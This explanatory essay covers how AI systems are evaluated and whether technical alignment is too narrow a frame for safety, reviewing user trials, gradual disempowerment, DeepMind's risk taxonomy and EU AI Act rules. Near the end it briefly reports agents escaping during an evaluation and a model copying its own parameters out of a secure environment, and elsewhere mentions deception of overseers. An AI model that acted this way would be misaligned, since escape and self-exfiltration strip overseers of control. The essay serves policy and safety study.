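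ImpactBench is a clear advance on scoring single answers, but it doesn't measure impact on humans. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that a model that passes a test of supporting users' agency has not been shown to make anyone more independent. Their conversations are also stress tests, so the failure rates don't indicate how often the same failures happen in ordinary use. Because no user takes part, this is still capability evaluation in Weidinger and colleagues' terms, though it is unusually realistic.

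### Do model scores predict what happens to people?

A randomised trial of medical advice suggests that leaving users out of an evaluation matters a great deal. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems from a set of ten. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, with options from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked.

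Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right next step in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. On both measures, people using the models did no better than the control group. Participants often left out important symptoms and did not always use the model's correct suggestions. Bean and colleagues also had AI models play the patients, but these simulations did not predict how real people would do, which is a strong reason not to treat simulated users as a replacement for human ones.

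In that trial, a high score did not lead to the expected benefit. High scores can also be a sign of danger, as in biology, where models do well on tests of laboratory knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a laboratory workflow using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The workflow was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only nine people finished, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

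Both trials tested older models, from 2024 in the medical trial and from mid-2025 in the biology trial. Today's models are far more capable, so neither result reliably predicts how patients or novices would do now. For example, a newer model might prompt the patient for the missing symptom.

The trials show that a model's score can be a badly wrong estimate of what people will achieve with it. Scores are still useful, because a model that can't recognise a condition is unlikely to help a patient recognise it, and a benchmark will reveal that inability in an afternoon. It makes sense to use capability tests to rule systems out, and to ask for evidence from real users before concluding that a system helps or endangers people.

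### A measured effect on science

Evidence about whole institutions is harder to find, but science is unusually well documented. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million research papers, using a language model to identify those that relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics across science and 22% less engagement between scientists.

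A test of the AI tools or a study of individual scientists at work would have missed the narrowing. Each scientist may be choosing sensibly by moving to problems where data are plentiful and AI works well, while the field as a whole explores less. However, the study is observational, and ambitious or well-funded scientists may have taken up AI sooner. Many of the papers also used older kinds of machine learning, so the figures don't measure the effect of chatbots on research.

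### Why broader evaluation is difficult

Studies with people are slow compared with the pace at which AI companies release models. The biology trial ran from June to August 2025, and by the time Hong and colleagues reported it in February 2026, the companies had newer models. Researchers can shorten the delay by preparing the design and recruiting participants in advance, but some harms, such as growing dependence on a companion chatbot, take months to appear. Weidinger and colleagues connect this to Collingridge's dilemma, which is that evaluation has the most power to shape a technology early on, when the least is known about its effects.

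If a product seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 participants will probably miss the harm, but the product would seriously harm 100,000 people if a billion used it. Small trials can also mislead because effects change with scale. An AI tool that improves job applications may help the first few applicants who use it but do little for anyone once every applicant has it.

Establishing the cause of a change is hardest at the level of society, where researchers usually can't give AI to one country and withhold it from another. Sometimes they can compare places that already have different levels of access to an AI system. Weidinger and colleagues cite one such comparison, of activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after count, but it assumes that nothing else relevant differed between the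 places.

Someone also has to decide what counts as harm and how much of it is acceptable. In the invented example, an evaluator could count wrong answers, published errors or misinformed people, and which product looks worse depends on that choice. Experts often disagree about these judgments. When several experts judged the same ImpactBench conversations on four metrics, pairs of them gave the same verdict in 44% to 73% of cases, depending on the metric. They agreed least about whether a model was properly supporting a student's learning.

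Capability testing also involves value judgements, even when they look like technical choices, so it would be a mistake to retreat to it on the ground that it is more objective. For example, Rauh and colleagues found that 23% of evaluations of representation and toxicity harms measured bias through associations between occupations and two genders, which leaves out religion, disability, age and much else. Weidinger and colleagues want evaluators to document these choices, and want thresholds for acceptable performance to come from expert groups, democratic institutions or deliberation that includes the people affected.

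The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) attempted layered testing in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). ARIA combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing in one evaluation, as described in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026). Model testing belongs to the capability layer, field testing covers real use, and red-teaming can inform both. None of the three would normally measure changes in public trust or the labour market, so the design is better suited to evaluating effects on users than on society.

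Choong and colleagues at NIST and Carnegie Mellon University suspect that AI systems often do worse in practice than in the laboratory partly because the test scenarios are unrealistic. They asked specialists in financial services how their sector uses AI, for instance to draft credit memos or report suspicious transactions. They then used a language model to help turn the answers into 107 detailed scenarios, with human review at each stage. Each scenario specifies who uses the system, who else it affects, and what benefits and harms to look for. The scenarios are meant for future tests, so there are no results yet. They would let an evaluator compare two systems in the same job, which general benchmark scores don't allow.

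## Is technical alignment too narrow a frame for AI safety?

Most published safety evaluations and most alignment research focus on the model itself. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a one-page editorial in *Science* on 14 July 2023, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit the present and future dangers of advanced AI. Governments were taking up the subject at the time, and Britain had put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce and was planning a summit. The big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harm from existing products.

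The philosopher Lazar returned to the theme that November at a Stanford meeting, which Valenzuela and Harding (2024) describe in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*. He told the participants that the best hope of setting a goal such as "safety" is to combine deep technical work with an equally good understanding of how technology interacts with incentives and power.

The complaint that alignment is too narrow can mean three different things:

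- **Alignment is insufficient.** AI systems could all do what their designers intend and the result could still be disastrous. To support this, one needs a believable chain of events in which no system disobeys, and evidence that its links would hold.
- **Alignment gets too much attention and money.** Budgets and staff numbers bear on this, along with some estimate of what the next pound would achieve elsewhere.
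- **The wrong people decide what "safe" means.** This matters most if other people would choose differently and AI systems would behave differently as a result.

One can accept any of these claims and reject the others. For example, alignment could be insufficient for safety and still be underfunded if nobody yet knows how to do it reliably.

### How obedient systems could still do harm

In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and Russell classify society-wide risks from AI by who is accountable for them. One of their six types is the diffusion of responsibility, where no one in particular is to blame. They cite the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage.

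Their fictional story of a "production web" has a worse ending. Companies adopt software that recommends profitable decisions, and managers gradually let it manage their staff. Firms that insist on human workers cannot match their rivals' prices, so they automate or close. Automated firms prefer to trade with one another because doing so is faster, until construction, freight, utilities and manufacturing form a self-sufficient loop. Living standards rise at first. But auditors can no longer follow what the companies are doing, and by the time everyone agrees that the companies are using up farmland and drinking water, people depend on them too much to shut them down safely.

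It is debatable whether the software in this story is aligned. It learned its goals by imitating business leaders, who wanted profit, size, market share and status. But an alignment researcher could fairly argue that software that uses up its owners' drinking water is not doing what they intended. The story is better evidence that competition can remove the opportunities to notice and correct a bad goal.

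*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a more direct case, which doesn't require any AI system to have a bad goal. It begins with why economies and states serve people. People vote and choose what to buy, but economies and states also need them. Pay for human labour makes up about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending about 70%, and governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

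Now suppose AI does most of this work better and more cheaply. A firm that keeps people in charge loses business to firms that don't, much as the careful developer in the earlier example lost to the fast one. Each firm's AI still does what the firm asks. Workers' share of income shrinks, and so does the spending that gave firms a reason to care what people want. The government taxes AI profits instead of wages, so it has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states funded by oil revenue. Human police and soldiers can refuse an order, which limits what a government can do to its own people, but automated forces might not refuse.

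This could happen during a boom. In a hypothetical economy that produces 100 and pays 60 in wages, AI raises output to 1,000. If labour's share falls to 10%, wages rise to 100. Workers are richer but receive a smaller share of the economy's income, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. If labour's share instead falls to 3%, wages drop to 30, and AI companies may also be bidding up the price of land and energy. People who could no longer afford necessities would then face absolute disempowerment.

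Income from shares or state payments could make up for the lost wages. But people who live on state payments have less influence over the state than people whose taxes fund it, so redistribution would ease the economic problem while making the political problem worse. Companies could also spend their new wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

This argument is about incentives, and its main premise is untested. Labour's share of US GDP has stayed close to 60% for over a century, through several waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it could replace people in almost every kind of mental work, so displaced workers could not move into more complex jobs. They propose tracking labour's share, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation. If AI came to do most mental work and none of these changed much,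 their argument would be much weaker.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, but in these scenarios society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. That is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that the same changes would weaken people's ability to do so. Still, they say much more about how resistance could fail than about how it could succeed. The objection makes gradual disempowerment look less likely but isn't especially reassuring, because Jedlička expects the resistance itself to cause serious social conflict, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives.

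### What alignment can still do

Alignment may be necessary even if it is not sufficient. A society that had solved every incentive problem would still be in danger from powerful AI systems that ignored instructions. Some of the remedies that Kulveit and colleagues suggest also depend on alignment. Besides better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining, they want AI delegates that argue for people's interests, and these would do more harm than good if they secretly served someone else.

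Well-aligned AI might therefore help people coordinate against the pressures that threaten them. It would also help their opponents. A company's aligned AI would lobby as diligently as a trade union's would bargain, and the company could probably afford more of it. How much ordinary people gained would depend on who had access to good systems and what the rules allowed.

Broadening the frame also makes risks harder to assess. Google DeepMind's paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), treats misalignment as a property of the AI system itself. Deception of overseers is hard to detect, but researchers can at least assess misalignment for a given input by examining the model alone. To assess other risks, the paper says, they have to look at how people deploy the model. Researchers have no comparable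 test of whether an economy still serves people, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that many of the things they want to measure lack an outside reference point. A field responsible for every harm involving AI could also struggle to decide what to do first.

### Why Google DeepMind set structural risks aside

Shah and colleagues name four areas of risk but plan for only two of them.

| Risk area | How the harm comes about | Shah and colleagues' plan |
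|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes | Keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | Train the model better, and use monitoring and access limits in case training fails |
| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without knowing that it will | Outside the paper's scope |
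| Structural risks | People, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented the harm | Outside the paper's scope |

Misalignment and mistakes together cover roughly what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called accidents. Shah and colleagues' definition of structural risk also resembles Zwetsloot and Dafoe's question about whether a change in one actor's behaviour would matter, and Dafoe co-authored both works. Shah and colleagues accept that their four areas overlap.

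Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they think ordinary safety engineering can handle them. An AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it didn't know that the line needed maintenance, but testing, staged release and automatic checks on its actions would make severe harm unlikely. They leave out structural risks because these form "a much bigger category", each may need its own remedy, and a developer can do little about them alone, since they often call for new norms or institutions. Even what counts as a solution may be a political question. They include the gradual loss of human control among these risks, citing Kulveit and colleagues.

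This is a sensible way to limit a technical paper, and Shah and colleagues describe technical solutions as "only half of the picture", with governance as the other half. They also expect better alignment to help with structural problems, since regulators can set stricter requirements for models that developers know how to steer. But how hard a problem is for one company to solve doesn't show how large the problem is. If every developer reasons this way, someone else has to do the governance work. The case for leaving out mistakes is also weaker if Leveson is right, because checking only components would not have revealed the danger at Moerdijk.

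### What the field studies

*What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?* (2025) starts by defining AI safety research as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems. Work on biased lending software then qualifies as fully as work on deceptive models. The paper finds this definition in tension with the field's habits of describing its goal in terms of catastrophes from future systems and treating itself as a branch of safety engineering. The second habit is awkward for sociotechnical writers, many of whom rely on safety engineering. At the Stanford workshop, someone asked whether STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, could address intentional harm. Shalaleh Rismani, who had presented the method, thought a security framework was usually better for that.

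Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared papers on AI ethics and AI safety. Their 1,770 ethics papers are the full proceedings of two conferences, AIES and FAccT, since 2018. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so they took 383 papers from an earlier review and gathered 1,397 more from 35 laboratories and other organisations and from individual researchers, up to 9 July 2025. They compared the vocabulary of the titles and abstracts by computer. One of them then read each title and abstract and assigned up to three categories of risk and of remedy.

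The ethics papers dealt most often with discrimination and exclusion, and the safety papers with badly specified systems, lack of monitoring and unreliable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. Ethics researchers often worked with the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never did. Only the safety papers had methods for monitoring a model's written reasoning. Both groups worried about opaque models, poor benchmarks and weak governance. The safety papers have grown more similar to the ethics papers over time, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound alike.

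These results count against the crudest version of the complaint, that safety researchers think only about the model. Systemic risks that build up gradually were among the most frequent topics in the safety papers' large "lack of monitoring" category. But the results can't show whether alignment gets too large a share of resources. The two collections are almost the same size because of how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled them, and the study did not cover funding. It also left out blog posts, where much safety research first appears. The spending that Lazar and Nelson mentioned is more relevant, but £100 million for a taskforce doesn't show what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

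Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", partly because they found it unclear what the term means in practice or how the work differs from existing safety research. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says that only a sociotechnical approach is adequate. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) begin to answer it in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, which collects proposals for safety work that could benefit from treating AI as part of a larger social system. Victoria Krakovna co-wrote both this agenda and the Google DeepMind paper, and David Krueger co-wrote both the agenda and *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the two approaches do not belong to opposing groups of researchers.

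### Who decides what "safe" means

At the Stanford workshop, Shazeda Ahmed described the AI safety community as close-knit, with its own forums, vocabulary and key texts, and strong ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Such a community organises quickly but may leave out other people's concerns.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that a result from technical alignment research shows why this is dangerous. Suppose an AI planner divides 12 units of money among a town's transport, housing and parks. If it values all three equally, and each extra unit does less good than the last, it gives 4 to each. If its goals leave out parks, it gives 6 each to transport and housing and nothing to parks. Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that optimising an incomplete list of goals can eventually make things arbitrarily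 bad by the standard of the full list. If each goal belongs to a different person, anyone whose goal is left off the list loses as the others gain. Audience members pointed out that the proof treats the goals as independent. If better transport also meant fewer car parks and more green space, the park users might not lose.

Two experiments presented at the workshop tested whether people other than developers would write different rules. Researchers at Google DeepMind held focus groups with members of four marginalised groups in the United States and used the discussions to write rules for a model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to propose rules and vote on them. Both sets of rules differed significantly from developers' rules. Anthropic also trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own. The two models performed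 equally well, and the one trained on the public's rules showed slightly less bias on a standard test.

The wording of the rules therefore depends on who writes them, but in the one case where researchers trained models on both versions, they measured only a small effect on behaviour. Developers also ran both exercises, chose the questions, and decided what to do with the answers. Members of the public who can edit a chatbot's rules still have no say in whether a company releases it or how fast the company builds the next one.

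### Rules for models and rules for uses

Lawmakers face a similar dispute when they decide where to attach legal duties. The European Union's AI Act attaches some to general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this narrowly as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' wide reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce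 the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Job losses caused by thousands of modest AI tools could be a systemic risk in the *International AI Safety Report*'s sense but would fall outside the EU AI Act's definition. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, uses the term more broadly. It requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks from how people use their services, as well as from the services' design.

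The case for regulating models is that one safeguard at the source can protect every product built on the model, and can apply before deployment. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that, under EU guidelines, a serious cybersecurity breach includes a model copying its own parameters out of a secure environment. OpenAI's escaped agents did their damage during an evaluation, so a duty that began only when customers used the model would have come too late.

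In *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Mulligan, Marda and Wang argue that regulators should look beyond the model, starting from a harm and working backwards through everything that contributes to it. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities spent $14.5 billion on flood defences for New Orleans, but depleted public services and other deteriorating infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. Similarly, a safeguard in one model does little if an attacker can get round it or switch to another model. As an alternative to focusing on the model, Mulligan and colleagues point to US guidance, issued under President Biden and reissued under President Trump, that tells federal agencies to assess each use of AI that affects people's rights or safety.

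Their main example is sexual images made or shared without the subject's consent. Those who compile training data can remove such images, and model developers can block their models from producing new ones. Payment companies can refuse to serve the sites that sell them, and a 2025 US law requires platforms to set up a process for removing them when a victim reports them. Charities that victims trust keep databases that help companies recognise known images. A rule for models alone would do nothing about real photographs, but Mulligan and colleagues accept that controls on the model are well suited to fake ones, because the model's output is itself the harm.

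Their example supports using both kinds of rule. So does *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), which says policy tends to work better the more precisely it identifies the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. That actor is the developer when a model is stolen, and more likely the hospital when its staff misuse a diagnostic tool. The balance between the two kinds of rule may also shift over time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which models exist becomes less feasible as more developers can build them, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper recommends that societies also prepare, so that a capability does less harm once it has spread.

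Gradual disempowerment would be difficult to prevent with either kind of rule. People's influence could shrink across the economy even if every model passed its tests and every firm could justify each use. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest rules for institutions, such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI systems owning assets, and taxes on AI revenue that subsidise human participation. They expect such limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule reduces profits, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind those that don't.
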